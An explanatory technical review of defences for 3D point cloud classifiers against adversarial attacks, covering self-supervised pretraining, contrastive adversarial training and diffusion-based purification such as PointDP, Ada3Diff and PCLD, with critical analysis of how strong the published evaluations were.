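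Sun and colleagues tried three pretraining tasks. In the first, they rotated each cloud to one of 6 or 18 fixed orientations, and the network predicted which one.

The second pretraining task is a 3D jigsaw. It divides the space from −1 to 1 on each axis into 27 or 64 cubes, shuffles them, and trains the network to predict each point's original cube from its new coordinates alone. With 64 cubes, each side is 0.5 long. A point at (0.30, −0.80, 0.10) lies in the third cube along x, the first along y and the third along z. If the shuffle moves that cube to first along x and fourth along y, and leaves its z position unchanged, the point lands at (−0.70, 0.70, 0.10).

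The third task is reconstruction, in which an autoencoder compresses the cloud into 1,024 numbers and rebuilds it from them. The decoder, FoldingNet, starts with points on a flat sheet, on a sphere or in a random Gaussian cluster, and moves them in two stages to match the object. The loss is the Chamfer distance between the rebuilt cloud and the original.

### Pretraining, then adversarial fine-tuning

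The procedure has three steps:

1. Train the network on one of the tasks for 250 epochs (passes over the training data), using either clean or attacked clouds.
2. Remove the output layers that belong to the task and attach a classifier.
3. Run adversarial training on all the weights for another 250 epochs, now with class labels.

When pretraining uses attacked point clouds, the attack on the rotation and jigsaw tasks raises the task's own loss. For the autoencoder, Sun and colleagues instead use an attack designed to change the encoder's 1,024 output numbers as much as possible, and they train the encoder to keep those numbers stable.

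Training uses a PGD-7 attack with steps of 0.01, and testing uses PGD-200, both at ε = 0.05. The seven training steps cover at most 0.07, so they cannot cross the full permitted interval, which is 0.10 wide.

Before testing any pretraining, Sun and colleagues improved the baseline. They lowered the learning rate in steps instead of smoothly. They removed PointNet's alignment networks (T-Nets) because an attacker who disturbs the matrix they predict changes every point at once. In PCT, they applied EdgeConv to every point instead of first picking representative points, because the choice of points changes as the attack moves the cloud.

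These changes alone raised robust accuracy from 33.6% to 37.9% for PointNet, from 58.7% to 62.0% for DGCNN and from 44.2% to 49.1% for PCT. PCT's 4.9-point gain is more than twice what pretraining later added on ModelNet40. Differences in training recipes also make it risky to compare results between papers. An adversarially trained PointNet with maximum pooling scored only 16.1% under PGD-200 at the same ε in the 2020 pooling experiments, which used different augmentation and smaller steps in the training attack.

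### How much pretraining adds

The table gives accuracy under PGD-200, first on ModelNet40 and then on ScanObjectNN. Each cell shows the best version of a task.

| Pretraining task | PointNet | DGCNN | PCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.9% / 23.7% | 62.0% / 30.9% | 49.1% / 20.5% |
| Rotation | 48.3% / 25.3% | 64.1% / 36.8% | 50.8% / 28.7% |
| Autoencoder | 50.0% / 25.5% | 63.3% / 38.0% | 50.7% / 24.8% |
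| Jigsaw | 52.1% / 25.5% | 67.4% / 41.3% | 51.3% / 27.4% |
| Best ensemble | 53.5% / 27.3% | 69.4% / 42.6% | 57.9% / 28.9% |

Pretraining on the jigsaw task gives the best single network on ModelNet40 for all three architectures, with clean accuracy within about one point of the baseline. On the scanned objects in ScanObjectNN, DGCNN gains 10.4 points and PCT gains 8.2, but PointNet gains only 1.8, losing most of the large improvement it showed on ModelNet40's computer-drawn objects.

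Picking the best of fourteen settings by their test results biases the comparison towards pretraining, but this explains little of the gain. When Sun and colleagues repeated the best setting with five random seeds, accuracy on ModelNet40 averaged 51.8%, 66.9% and 51.0%, compared with 37.9%, 61.7% and 48.9% for the baseline.

Sun and colleagues don't separate the effect of self-supervised pretraining from the effect of longer training. The pretrained networks had 250 more epochs than the baseline, and the paper reports no baseline trained for 500 epochs. It also reports no network pretrained to classify clean objects before adversarial training. Either might achieve part of the gain without self-supervision.

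The pretraining stage did not need attacked clouds. Averaged over the seven task settings on ModelNet40, including them slightly lowered the final robust accuracy for PointNet and DGCNN and made almost no difference for PCT. On ScanObjectNN, including them raised it by 3.4 points for DGCNN and 2.4 for PCT. So most of PointNet's gain comes from pretraining without adversarial examples.

The improvement also holds at perturbation budgets not used in training. At ε = 0.02, PointNet's accuracy rises from 63.2% to 76.0%, and at ε = 0.06 it rises from 25.1% to 43.2%. Jigsaw pretraining also helped when Sun and colleagues trained and tested DGCNN against attacks that drop or add points instead of shifting them. Its robust accuracy on ScanObjectNN rose from 77.1% to 80.7% with dropped points and from 63.5% to 68.2% with added points.

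They then tested the networks on attacks not used in training: PGD with momentum, the self-tuning PGD from AutoAttack, and attacks on the margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class. Pretraining added 2.6 to 15.3 points on ModelNet40 and 1.0 to 10.1 on ScanObjectNN. But these attacks all follow the network's gradient, so, like PGD, they are weak if the gradient is misleading.

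### Combining networks from different tasks

Adversarial examples made for a network pretrained on one task often failed on a network pretrained on another. Accuracy was at least about ten points higher under these transferred attacks than under a direct attack. Sun and colleagues therefore combined three networks, one per pretraining task, by taking either the mean or the maximum of their scores for each class, and attacked the combination with PGD-200.

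The ensembles reached 53.5% with PointNet, 69.4% with DGCNN and 57.9% with PCT. These results are 1.4, 2.0 and 6.6 points higher than the best single network's, but the ensembles need three times the computation at test time.

The ensembles may not need different pretraining tasks. Sun and colleagues also trained five networks with the same pretraining but different random seeds, and adversarial examples transferred about as poorly among those, again with a gap of about ten points. An ensemble of three jigsaw networks might do just as well.

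### Why joint training can hurt

Instead of pretraining, a trainer can run both tasks at once. The network then has a shared body with weights $\theta_m$, a classifier with weights $\theta_h$ and a separate output branch for the self-supervised task with weights $\theta_c$. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L_f(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta_m, \theta_h) + \lambda L_t(x_t,\, y_t;\, \theta_m, \theta_c)\right]$$

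where $L_f$ is the classification loss, $L_t$ is the loss on the self-supervised task, and $x_t$ and $y_t$ are the altered cloud and its self-made answer. Sun and colleagues set λ to 1. Only the classification clouds are under attack.

Joint training still helped PointNet, which reached 46.7% robust accuracy on ModelNet40. DGCNN barely changed, with results between 60.7% and 62.3%. PCT fell from 49.1% to between 40.9% and 44.3% with the rotation and jigsaw tasks, and was lowest with the 64-cube jigsaw.

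Joint training does help in image classification. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to the network's input. A rotated or cut-up picture keeps its colour values, whereas a rotated or shuffled point cloud has completely different coordinates. In the 64-cube jigsaw, a point can move by 1.5 along an axis, thirty times ε. Sun and colleagues normalised the features of each kind of input separately, but the network still has to process two very different kinds with the same weights. They expect this to harm PCT most because attention lets every point affect every other.

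The autoencoder results support this account, because that task uses the same unaltered clouds as classification and PCT stayed between 48.7% and 49.2% with it. But PointNet also reads raw coordinates, and it gained 8.8 points from joint training with the same jigsaw task that lowered PCT's score by 8.2. And on ScanObjectNN, PCT lost almost nothing. Conflicting inputs may be part of the cause, but they aren't enough to predict which network will do worse or on which data.

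### Do local features explain the gains?

Sun and colleagues attribute both DGCNN's lead and the jigsaw task's success to local features. A point cloud has no texture, so the features of a small neighbourhood mostly describe how smooth the surface is there. If those features change little when points shift, the attack affects the output less. DGCNN builds such features with EdgeConv, and the jigsaw task trains a network to recognise fragments that are out of place.

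PointNet gained 14.2 points from jigsaw pretraining, far more than DGCNN's 5.4 or PCT's 2.2. Learning the smoothness of local patches cannot explain PointNet's gain, because PointNet computes no neighbourhood features.

DGCNN's features soon stop being local. Each EdgeConv layer draws on 20 neighbours, which may lie far apart in the deeper layers, so a point's features can depend on about 400 others after two layers and on nearly the whole cloud after three. Sun and colleagues don't report how much the features at each layer change under attack, which would be a direct test.

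### What happens without gradients

The ranking of the three networks also depends on the attack. In *PointDP*, the same group attacked adversarially trained networks with two methods that use no gradients from the network. One was SPSA. The other, Nattack, learns a probability distribution from which random changes are likely to fool the network. The results are for ModelNet40 at ε = 0.05:

| Network | No attack | PGD | AutoAttack | SPSA | Nattack |
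|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 87.8% | 52.1% | 40.5% | 56.7% | 55.1% |
| DGCNN | 90.6% | 67.4% | 56.4% | 7.8% | 5.4% |
| PCT | 89.7% | 51.3% | 47.2% | 11.4% | 6.5% |

DGCNN drops from first place to last. An attack with less information beats the white-box attacks by about 50 points on DGCNN and 40 on PCT, a clear sign of gradient obfuscation. The results fit the explanation, also given in *PointDP*, that neighbour searches cause the obfuscation. Gradient-based attacks remain stronger against PointNet, which has no neighbour search.

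It is not entirely clear which networks these are. *PointDP* describes them as trained with standard adversarial training, and the clean accuracies of DGCNN and PCT match the 2021 baseline without pretraining. But all three PGD figures exactly match those of the best pretrained networks. The objection applies either way, because pretraining does not remove the neighbour search.

The tested DGCNN's worst-case accuracy is therefore at most 5.4%, and PCT's is at most 6.5%. The 67.4% and 51.3% mostly measure how often PGD fails to find adversarial examples that exist. The gains of 5.4 and 2.2 points from pretraining could be real, or pretraining could just make PGD's search a little harder. Telling which would require SPSA or Nattack results for networks with and without pretraining, which neither paper reports. The ensembles of DGCNNs and PCTs have the same problem.

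The transfer and noise tests that Sun and colleagues ran in 2021 could not have revealed the weakness. Adversarial examples made with one DGCNN's gradient tend to miss the same weaknesses in another DGCNN, and random noise is not chosen to cause misclassification.

PointNet's result holds up better. AutoAttack lowers its accuracy to 40.5%, so the earlier figure of 52.1% was too high. But the 2021 tests also found a gain from pretraining under AutoAttack. Sun and colleagues' peer-reviewed 2023 version of the re-test retains the objection to adversarial training. To its credit, the group published evidence against its own earlier numbers, but no independent group seems to have repeated the test.

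### PointACL: contrastive pretraining under attack

Contrastive learning is another way to pretrain without labels. The trainer makes two altered versions of each object, for example by rotating, cropping or jittering it. The network learns to give versions of the same object similar features and different objects dissimilar ones. In a small trial by Sun and colleagues, contrastive pretraining did no better than rotation pretraining. It brought PointNet to 47.5% robust accuracy and DGCNN to 62.7%, and left PCT at 49.1%. The team suspected that ModelNet40 is too small for contrastive learning.

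Huang, An and colleagues (2022), in *PointACL*, added adversarial examples to the contrastive stage. Contrastive methods usually pass the encoder's features through an extra network, the projector, before comparing them, and discard the projector afterwards. Earlier adversarial versions attacked the projected features, although the attacker will later face the unprojected ones. PointACL attacks the encoder's own output e(x):

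$$\delta = \arg\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} D_{KL}\left(e(x),\, e(x+\delta)\right)$$

The KL divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how much the two outputs differ, and training pulls the attacked and clean features back together. PointACL also compares each object with a reduced version that keeps only the points near edges and corners. It finds these points by estimating the direction perpendicular to the surface from a small and a large neighbourhood and looking for places where the two estimates differ, since they agree on flat surfaces.

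Huang and colleagues pretrained a PointNet this way, froze it, and trained a single linear layer on top with ModelNet40's labels. Under a seven-step attack at ε = 0.01, accuracy was 27.51%, compared with 4.03% after ordinary contrastive pretraining and 10.25% for the better of two earlier adversarial methods. Clean accuracy fell from 86.33% to 80.71%.

Using unprojected features matters less than the PointACL paper suggests, since the two earlier methods both performed worse with the same change. Most of PointACL's improvement comes from the term that pulls attacked and clean features together, which raises robust accuracy from 11.94% to 25.77%.

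Supervised adversarial training reached 44.49% in the same table, with higher clean accuracy too. Even that baseline looks weak, because Sun and colleagues' PointNet without pretraining kept 63.2% accuracy under attack at twice the perturbation budget and with many more attack steps. PointACL could be useful to someone who must keep the encoder frozen. The results cover only that case, so it remains untested as a starting point for adversarial fine-tuning.

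### PointCAT: contrastive learning with labels

*PointCAT* (Huang, Dong and colleagues, 2022) uses a contrastive loss during adversarial training rather than in a separate pretraining stage. The method requires labels. Its loss pulls together the features of all objects in a class, both clean and corrupted, and separates the classes.

PointCAT computes a prototype for each class. It starts with a cloud of random points and adjusts them to maximise the gap between the network's score for that class and its highest score for any other. The features of the resulting cloud become the prototype, and training pulls the features of each object towards the prototype of its class. PointCAT also replaces PGD with a second network trained to generate the attacks used in training.

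The table lists the success rates of attacks against PointNet on ModelNet40, where lower is better for the defender. The C&W attack searches for a small change to the point cloud that fools the classifier, much like Xiang and colleagues' original method, listed as 3D-Adv.

| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training | PointCAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 99.96% | 82.62% | 67.99% |
| C&W | 100.00% | 93.40% | 85.94% |
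| AutoAttack | 95.30% | 65.19% | 63.90% |
| 3D-Adv | 99.88% | 94.81% | 37.07% |
| AdvPC | 99.84% | 78.61% | 57.54% |
| GeoA3 | 100.00% | 99.60% | 74.27% |

PointCAT appears much more robust than adversarial training under other attacks, but the difference is only 1.3 points under AutoAttack. Huang and colleagues ran AutoAttack without its only gradient-free component, which they considered hard to adapt to point clouds. They also tested PointCAT on DGCNN, where ten-step PGD succeeded 51.34% of the time and C&W 96.96%. Their black-box tests on DGCNN used only examples transferred from other networks, so the weakness that SPSA and Nattack exposed could be present here too. The PGD tests limit total movement to an L2 norm of about 1.11, so their results aren't comparable with those for PGD-200 at ε = 0.05.

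The evidence for PointCAT is stronger on sensor noise. It raised CurveNet's accuracy from 48.6% to 65.0% on simulated LiDAR scans and from 32.8% to 52.2% on noisier scans. Ordinary adversarial training gave 42.0% and 34.2%, respectively.

### Masked autoencoders and larger pretrained models

More recent pretraining mostly uses masked autoencoders. According to *Exploring Semantic Masked Autoencoder for Self-supervised Point Cloud Understanding* (2025), Point-MAE was the first for point clouds. It divides a cloud into patches, hides some at random and trains a transformer to reconstruct them. This resembles the 2021 reconstruction task but is harder because parts of the cloud are missing.

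Most robustness results for these models concern random corruption. *Target-Guided Adversarial Point Cloud Transformer Towards Recognition Against Real-world Corruptions* (2024) compares part-segmentation errors on corrupted clouds, scaled so that DGCNN's error is 100. Point-MAE scores 92.7 overall, and Point-BERT, another pretrained transformer, scores 103.3. Under random jitter, the corruption most like an attack that shifts points, both do worse than DGCNN, at 103.5 and 109.8. Large-scale pretraining by itself therefore doesn't make a network robust to small point movements.

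Fine-tuning can also undo some of the benefit of pretraining. *Point-Selection Fine-Tuning Framework for Robust Point Cloud Classification* (2026) fine-tuned Point-MAE for 200 epochs and measured its errors on damaged clouds every 50 epochs. Robustness improved at first and then declined when all weights were trained, but stayed steady when only the output layers were trained, though the error remained fairly high. These runs used ordinary fine-tuning, whereas Sun and colleagues fine-tuned on attacked clouds, which trains the network to stay robust.

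*Multimodal Robust Prompt Distillation for 3D Point Cloud Models* (2025) adds learned inputs called prompts to a point-cloud model and tests it against eight adversarial attacks. On ModelNet40, the method, MRPD, reaches 90.52% clean accuracy and averages 72.58% under attack. Its accuracy under individual attacks ranges from 89.14% for PGD to 39.99% for AdvPC, and an attacker can choose AdvPC. The PGD attack must be weak, because it only lowers the accuracy of the model without prompts from 70.99% to 63.82%.

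## Purifying the input with a learned model

DUP-Net and IF-Defense clean a cloud partly with fixed rules, such as spreading the points evenly over a surface. A purifier can instead learn where points belong by training on clean objects. Most recent learned purifiers use a diffusion model, a network that generates objects by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. The defender adds some noise to the attacked cloud, then runs only the last part of that process.

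### Adding noise and taking it away

Diffusion purification has three steps:

1. Add a chosen amount of Gaussian noise to every coordinate of the cloud.
2. Run a trained denoising network several times, removing part of the noise each time.
3. Give the result to the classifier.

If $x_a$ is the attacked cloud and η is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, the noisy cloud is

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\; x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\; \eta$$

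The defender chooses t*, the number of noise steps. As t* grows, α falls from 1 towards 0, so the cloud shrinks and the noise dominates.

To train the denoiser, researchers add known noise to clean objects and teach a network $\eta_\theta$ to predict it. One backward step then subtracts part of the predicted noise:

$$x(t-1) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta(t)}}\left(x(t) - \frac{\beta(t)}{\sqrt{1-\alpha(t)}}\; \eta_\theta(x(t), t)\right) + \sqrt{\beta(t)}\; \eta'$$

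Here β(t) is the share of noise for step t, and α(t) is the product of 1 − β over all steps up to t. The last term adds a little fresh noise, so two runs on the same cloud give different results. The network was trained only on clean objects with noise added, so it tends to move points to where they would lie on a clean object. This may remove the attacker's changes along with the noise.

The difficulty is choosing t*. The table follows one coordinate with a true value of 0.300, which an attacker has moved to 0.350.

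| α(t*) | True value after shrinking | Attacked value after shrinking | Standard deviation of the noise | Attacker's shift, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 | 0.300 | 0.350 | 0.010 | 5.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.298 | 0.348 | 0.100 | 0.5 |
| 0.50 | 0.212 | 0.247 | 0.707 | 0.05 |

When α is 0.9999, the attacker's shift is much larger than the noise, so the denoiser will probably preserve it. At 0.99, the original and shifted coordinates could easily have produced the same noisy coordinate. At 0.50, the noise is so large in a space two units wide that little of the object remains. The denoiser then has to generate much of the shape, and the result may belong to another class.

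Even at the middle setting, the noise hides the attack only when each coordinate is considered separately. An attack that moves all 3,072 coordinates by 0.05 has a Euclidean length of 2.77, about 28 times the standard deviation of the noise in that direction. The attack's overall pattern therefore survives the noise. Purification works only if the denoiser leaves that pattern out of its output, which its training does not guarantee.

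In *Ada3Diff*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) measured how extra noise affects CurveNet's accuracy on ModelNet40. Clean accuracy was 92.3% without a purifier, 89.1% with 10 noise steps, 87.2% with 15 and 86.4% with 20. Against AOF, an attack that distorts the object's coarse shape, accuracy was 85.6% with 10 steps, 85.8% with 15 and 83.6% with 20.

The best t* also depends heavily on the attack. *PCLD* (2024) searched for the best number of steps for each combination of classifier and attack. For CurveNet with ordinary diffusion purification, the best number was 95 against PGD, 10 against added points and zero against dropped points, which means turning the purifier off. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect can't tune t* this way.

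### PointDP

After finding gradient obfuscation in adversarially trained networks, Sun and colleagues proposed PointDP, which uses a 200-step diffusion model with t* set to 10. A point cloud has no texture to guide the denoiser, so PointDP adds an encoder that compresses the cloud into a code z, which $\eta_\theta$ takes as an extra input at every step. But the encoder computes z from the attacked cloud before any noise is added, so the attacker can also influence the result through z.

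PointDP does not change the classifier's architecture, but the classifier has to train on purified clouds because they differ slightly from the originals.

The evaluation covered six classifiers (PointNet, PointNet++, DGCNN, PCT, CurveNet and PointMLP) and, by the group's count, sixteen attacks. These include attacks that shift, add or drop points, and two that use no gradients. The table shows selected ModelNet40 results from the preprint, *PointDP*. The perturbation limit is ε = 0.05 for all but the last two attacks.

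| Attack | PointNet | PointNet++ | DGCNN | PCT | CurveNet | PointMLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, without PointDP | 90.1% | 92.8% | 92.5% | 92.8% | 93.2% | 93.5% |
| None | 86.8% | 87.9% | 86.9% | 87.0% | 88.0% | 88.2% |
| PGD on the classifier alone | 78.1% | 80.6% | 80.3% | 77.2% | 74.8% | 79.8% |
| PGD through the diffusion steps | 77.1% | 78.6% | 79.2% | 76.1% | 73.9% | 77.7% |
| AutoAttack with averaged gradients | 78.0% | 79.9% | 79.1% | 76.5% | 75.9% | 78.9% |
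| PGD on the encoder | 80.8% | 80.7% | 82.9% | 82.5% | 80.8% | 79.9% |
| AdvPC on the encoder | 69.9% | 76.8% | 79.4% | 79.8% | 72.9% | 75.4% |
| Nattack (no gradients) | 75.2% | 77.9% | 74.4% | 78.0% | 76.1% | 78.9% |
| PGD through the diffusion steps, total movement 1.25 | 78.9% | 73.3% | 73.3% | 71.2% | 70.7% | 75.1% |
| 200 dropped points | 61.3% | 72.1% | 73.5% | 75.9% | 74.1% | 74.4% |

Purification lowers clean accuracy by about five percentage points. Without PointDP, the shifting attacks reduce the accuracy of almost every network to zero or near zero. With PointDP, PointNet keeps 61.3% accuracy and the other five networks keep 70.7% to 74.4%, even when the attacker can choose freely among the attacks in the table.

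### How the attacks reached the classifier through the purifier

An attacker who knows about PointDP needs the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the original points. The loss depends on those points through every denoising step, so ordinary backpropagation would have to keep the intermediate results of all the steps in memory.

PointDP avoids this with the adjoint method, taken from DiffPure, an earlier diffusion purifier for images. The denoising process is written as a stochastic differential equation, which describes a path with a steady drift and random jitter. The attack first purifies the cloud and computes the loss gradient at the purified points. It then retraces the path towards the noisy cloud, updating the gradient along the way. This needs little memory, but the retraced path only approximates the original one, so the gradient is approximate too. PointDP calls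 this method BPDA, although the method differentiates the denoiser instead of replacing it with a simpler function.

As written, their formula carries the gradient back to the noisy points but omits the route through the encoder. The designers attacked that route separately by trying to make z as different as possible from the code of the clean cloud. That attack ignores the classifier's loss, so it has the same weakness as the attack on IF-Defense's implicit function. No attack described in the preprint combines both routes with the classification loss.

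### Were the adaptive attacks strong enough?

Knowing the defence barely helped the attacker. PGD through the diffusion steps lowered accuracy by only 0.9 to 2.1 points more than PGD on the classifier alone, and PGD on the encoder was weaker than the classifier-only attack on all six networks. The comparison is rough because the adaptive and gradient-free attacks used 128 test objects, while the others used the full test set. With 128 objects and an accuracy near 77%, the standard error is about 3.7 points. By contrast, DUP-Net's accuracy fell sharply once an attack accounted for the whole pipeline, so either PointDP is a very different kind of defence or the attacks didn't follow its gradient well.

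At ε = 0.05, Nattack lowered accuracy on PointNet, PointNet++ and DGCNN more than PGD through the diffusion steps did, which suggests gradient obfuscation. The gaps on PointNet and PointNet++ are too small to mean much in a sample of this size, but the gap on DGCNN is 4.8 points.

*PointDP* admits that its defence relies on gradient obfuscation, and argues that this is acceptable if the obfuscation is sophisticated enough. The argument has some force, because the defence's randomness also hampers gradient-free attacks, and neither SPSA nor Nattack broke it. But it is an odd position for a group whose main objection to adversarial training is gradient obfuscation. An attacker can average over the random choices, so the strength of the defence depends on how much computing power that takes.

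Later work on images gives reason to expect lower accuracy under stronger attacks. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) found that repeated denoising and randomness obfuscate gradients, and that PGD was more effective than AutoAttack against these defences. PointDP's results are consistent with this, since PGD through the diffusion steps matched or beat AutoAttack on nearly every network. *DiffAttack* (2023) added a loss on the intermediate denoising results to the loss on the final prediction, and beat earlier adaptive attacks by a large margin.

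The most direct criticism comes from *ADBM* (2024), which concluded that the adaptive tests of DiffPure were insufficient. It recommends PGD with the full gradient, many attack steps and averaging over many random runs. To save memory, the attacker stores some intermediate results and recomputes the rest. PointDP's adaptive attack follows DiffPure's, so the criticism probably applies to it too. Computing the full gradient should also be feasible for PointDP, which uses only ten noise steps and 1,024 points.

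*Improving Adversarial Robustness for 3D Point Cloud Recognition at Test-Time*, by another group, re-ran the same four kinds of adaptive attack on PointDP at ε = 0.05, and the results support the same conclusion. Each cell gives the accuracy PointDP's designers reported, followed by the accuracy in the re-run.

| Attack | PointNet++ | PCT | CurveNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.9% / 78.0% | 87.0% / 81.2% | 88.0% / 80.4% |
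| PGD through the diffusion steps | 78.6% / 64.5% | 76.1% / 69.1% | 73.9% / 65.0% |
| AutoAttack with averaged gradients | 79.9% / 66.1% | 76.5% / 70.5% | 75.9% / 67.7% |
| PGD on the encoder | 80.7% / 45.7% | 82.5% / 68.0% | 80.8% / 65.4% |
| AdvPC on the encoder | 76.8% / 38.9% | 79.8% / 50.3% | 72.9% / 49.7% |

The classifiers in the re-run had not been trained on purified clouds, which explains the lower clean accuracy and probably some of the lower robust accuracy. The clouds may also have had a different scale, which would change how large a budget of 0.05 is relative to the object. But a 10-point loss on clean objects doesn't obviously account for a 38-point loss under the encoder attack on PointNet++, so the encoder looks like a real weak point.

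On ScanObjectNN, the re-run PointDP was only 45.0% to 47.5% accurate without an attack. The encoder attack with AdvPC reduced PointNet++ to 16.5%.

Nobody seems to have repeated the stronger image attacks on a point-cloud purifier. Until someone does, PointDP's published accuracies are best treated as upper limits, and its true accuracy under attack may be much lower.

### Where the gains of 12.6 and 40.3 points come from

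The peer-reviewed paper by Sun and colleagues reports gains over the best earlier methods, from 12.6 percentage points over IF-Defense to 40.3 over the Lattice Point Classifier.

The 12.6 points can be reconstructed from the tables in *PointDP* by averaging over six classifiers and four attacks. The attacks are PGD and AdvPC, each run with a limit of 0.05 per coordinate and again with a total-movement limit of 1.25. PointDP averages 75.9%. IF-Defense averages 65.3% with one kind of implicit-function network and 61.3% with another, so the gaps are 10.6 and 14.6 points, and their mean is 12.6.

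In the tests of both PointDP and IF-Defense, the attacker targeted the classifier and ignored the purifier. The 12.6-point gain therefore measures the difference between the two defenses against an attacker who doesn't know about them, and is only weak evidence of which would be more robust against an attacker who does.

For the Lattice Point Classifier, a gap of 40.3 points implies an average accuracy of about 36%. Standard attacks were therefore enough to show that the 89.51% accuracy its designers reported under JGBA was far too high.

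### Ada3Diff: noise matched to the distortion

PointDP adds the same amount of noise to every cloud. Ada3Diff, developed at about the same time, first estimates how distorted a cloud is. For each point $x_i$, it fits a plane to the point's neighbourhood and measures the distance from the point to that plane:

$$d_i = |(x_i - p) \cdot n|$$

where p is the centre of the neighbourhood and n is a vector of length 1 perpendicular to the plane. The estimate for the cloud is the average of $d_i$ over all points. Suppose an attacker lifts one point 0.05 off a flat panel. The plane through its ten-point neighbourhood shifts slightly towards it, so $d_i$ is about 0.045. If the attacker slides the point 0.05 along the panel instead, $d_i$ stays at zero.

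Zhang and colleagues divided the estimates for clean objects into four ranges and assigned each range an amount of noise, up to 20 steps. They chose this maximum so the noise would usually exceed their attack budget of 0.18, more than three times the ε used for PointDP. Ada3Diff repeats the whole procedure four times. Its denoiser has no encoder, so the attacker can't bypass the noise through a code like z.

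When the attacker knew only the classifier, CurveNet's accuracy with Ada3Diff was 87.6% under PGD, 85.9% under AdvPC and 85.4% under AOF. With IF-Defense, it was 83.7%, 62.3% and 47.3%. When the attack dropped 200 points, the two defenses were nearly equal, at 78.1% and 77.6%. This was Ada3Diff's weakest result, since a purifier can't easily restore a missing part.

The adaptive noise adds little. With a fixed 20 steps, the same diffusion model scored 0.5 to 3.1 points lower than Ada3Diff. But with a fixed 10 steps, it was more accurate than the default Ada3Diff on clean objects and under all five attacks in the comparison. Zhang and colleagues allow 20 steps because, they say, more noise protects better against an attacker who knows the defence.

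Such an attacker reduced Ada3Diff's accuracy to 72.8% with 100 steps of PGD through the full defence, using BPDA with the identity function. In the same comparison, IF-Defense scored 32.0% and DUP-Net 22.6%. It is unclear whether the attack was rebuilt for each defence or only for Ada3Diff, but either way IF-Defense's worst-case accuracy at that budget can't exceed 32.0%.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their attack is not optimal. Its gradient leaves out how the denoiser responds to changes in the cloud, so it falls well short of the full-gradient test that ADBM recommends. The attack also doesn't try to manipulate the distortion estimate. An attacker who slides points along the surface could keep the estimate low, and Ada3Diff would then add the least noise. The 72.8% is therefore another upper limit, though it is more informative than PointDP's because the attack was noticeably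 stronger than one that ignored the purifier.

On an RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, purification took 0.68 seconds per object with 5 steps and 2.8 seconds with 20, plus 0.2 seconds for the distortion estimate. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether these times include all four rounds. Even the shorter time is too long for a robot that has to react to several objects a second.

### PCLD: denoising inside the network

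A small change to the input can grow as it passes through a network's layers. PCLD (Point Cloud Layerwise Diffusion) therefore purifies the input and then the features after each inner layer. Each layer has its own diffusion model, trained on that layer's features from clean objects. The classifier needs no retraining.

*PCLD* compares the method with PointDP on ModelNet40. Each cell gives the accuracy with PointDP, PCLD and IF-Defense, in that order.

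| Network | PGD, coordinate limit | PGD, total-movement limit |
|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 70.4% / 72.1% / 79.4% | 33.7% / 51.9% / 78.3% |
| PointNet++ | 67.8% / 68.0% / 72.7% | 72.6% / 73.1% / 83.7% |
| DGCNN | 75.1% / 76.1% / 71.4% | 77.4% / 79.4% / 81.9% |
| PCT | 55.6% / 69.3% / 72.1% | 62.0% / 73.7% / 81.0% |
| CurveNet | 77.7% / 78.7% / 66.4% | 74.9% / 76.9% / 80.4% |

PCLD improves on PointDP by 12 to 14 points for PCT and by 18 points for PointNet under the total-movement limit. Otherwise it gains two points or less. IF-Defense does better than both in eight of the ten comparisons, the opposite of what PointDP's designers found. The classifiers here were not retrained on purified clouds, which may put the diffusion methods at a disadvantage.

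Even these results are optimistic, because PCLD and PointDP both used the number of noise steps that worked best for each attack. For DGCNN, for example, PCLD used 45 steps after the second layer against PGD and 30 against C&W. In practice, the defender would have to choose one setting for all attacks, so accuracy would probably be lower.

The attacker knew the classifier but not the denoisers. An adaptive attack would have to pass gradients through up to five diffusion models in a row, which would be possible but would take a lot of computation. The paper lists the defense's extra computation as one of the method's open problems but doesn't report inference time.

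### Purified self-training: updating the classifier during use

Purified self-training (PST) keeps an existing purifier and updates the classifier during use. It is designed for a stream of unlabeled test objects, some clean and some attacked. For each batch of 32 objects, the method purifies the clouds, predicts their labels and treats the confident predictions as correct. It then takes a training step on randomly altered copies of those clouds.

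A prediction counts as confident if its highest class probability exceeds the average over the last 512 objects. If that average is 0.72, the network learns from a prediction with a probability of 0.80 but not from one with 0.65. The method also corrects for classes that the network predicts too often. With 40 classes, an even share is 2.5% each. If the network has lately given "desk" an average probability of 5%, the method halves the probability of "desk" and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1.

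Self-training can reinforce wrong labels, so PST adds a second loss that keeps the average and spread of the features close to those of the clean training data. For PCT without a purifier, self-training alone raised average accuracy under adaptive attacks from 53.3% to 59.8%, and adding the second loss raised it to 68.5%.

The next table compares the accuracy of PointDP alone and with PST under the adaptive attacks from the re-run. Half of the objects in the stream were attacked, and the accuracy is for that half.

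| Attack | PointNet++ | PCT | CurveNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD through the diffusion steps | 64.5% / 80.4% | 69.1% / 76.0% | 65.0% / 78.1% |
| AutoAttack with averaged gradients | 66.1% / 78.8% | 70.5% / 76.6% | 67.7% / 76.9% |
| PGD on the encoder | 45.7% / 78.7% | 68.0% / 81.9% | 65.4% / 85.1% |
| AdvPC on the encoder | 38.9% / 64.2% | 50.3% / 59.8% | 49.7% / 63.6% |

Clean accuracy also rises, from 78.0% to about 83% for PointNet++. Part of the gain must come from the classifier adapting to purified clouds, which PointDP normally achieves by retraining. PointDP's own PointNet++ reached 87.9% clean accuracy, so retraining in advance may still be better where the training data is available.

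The attacker knew PointDP and the classifier's original weights but not the updated ones, so the adversarial examples targeted a network that was no longer in use. As a check, the designers ran SPSA and Nattack, which also did less damage with PST than with PointDP alone. They took this as evidence that the gain doesn't come from hiding the weights.

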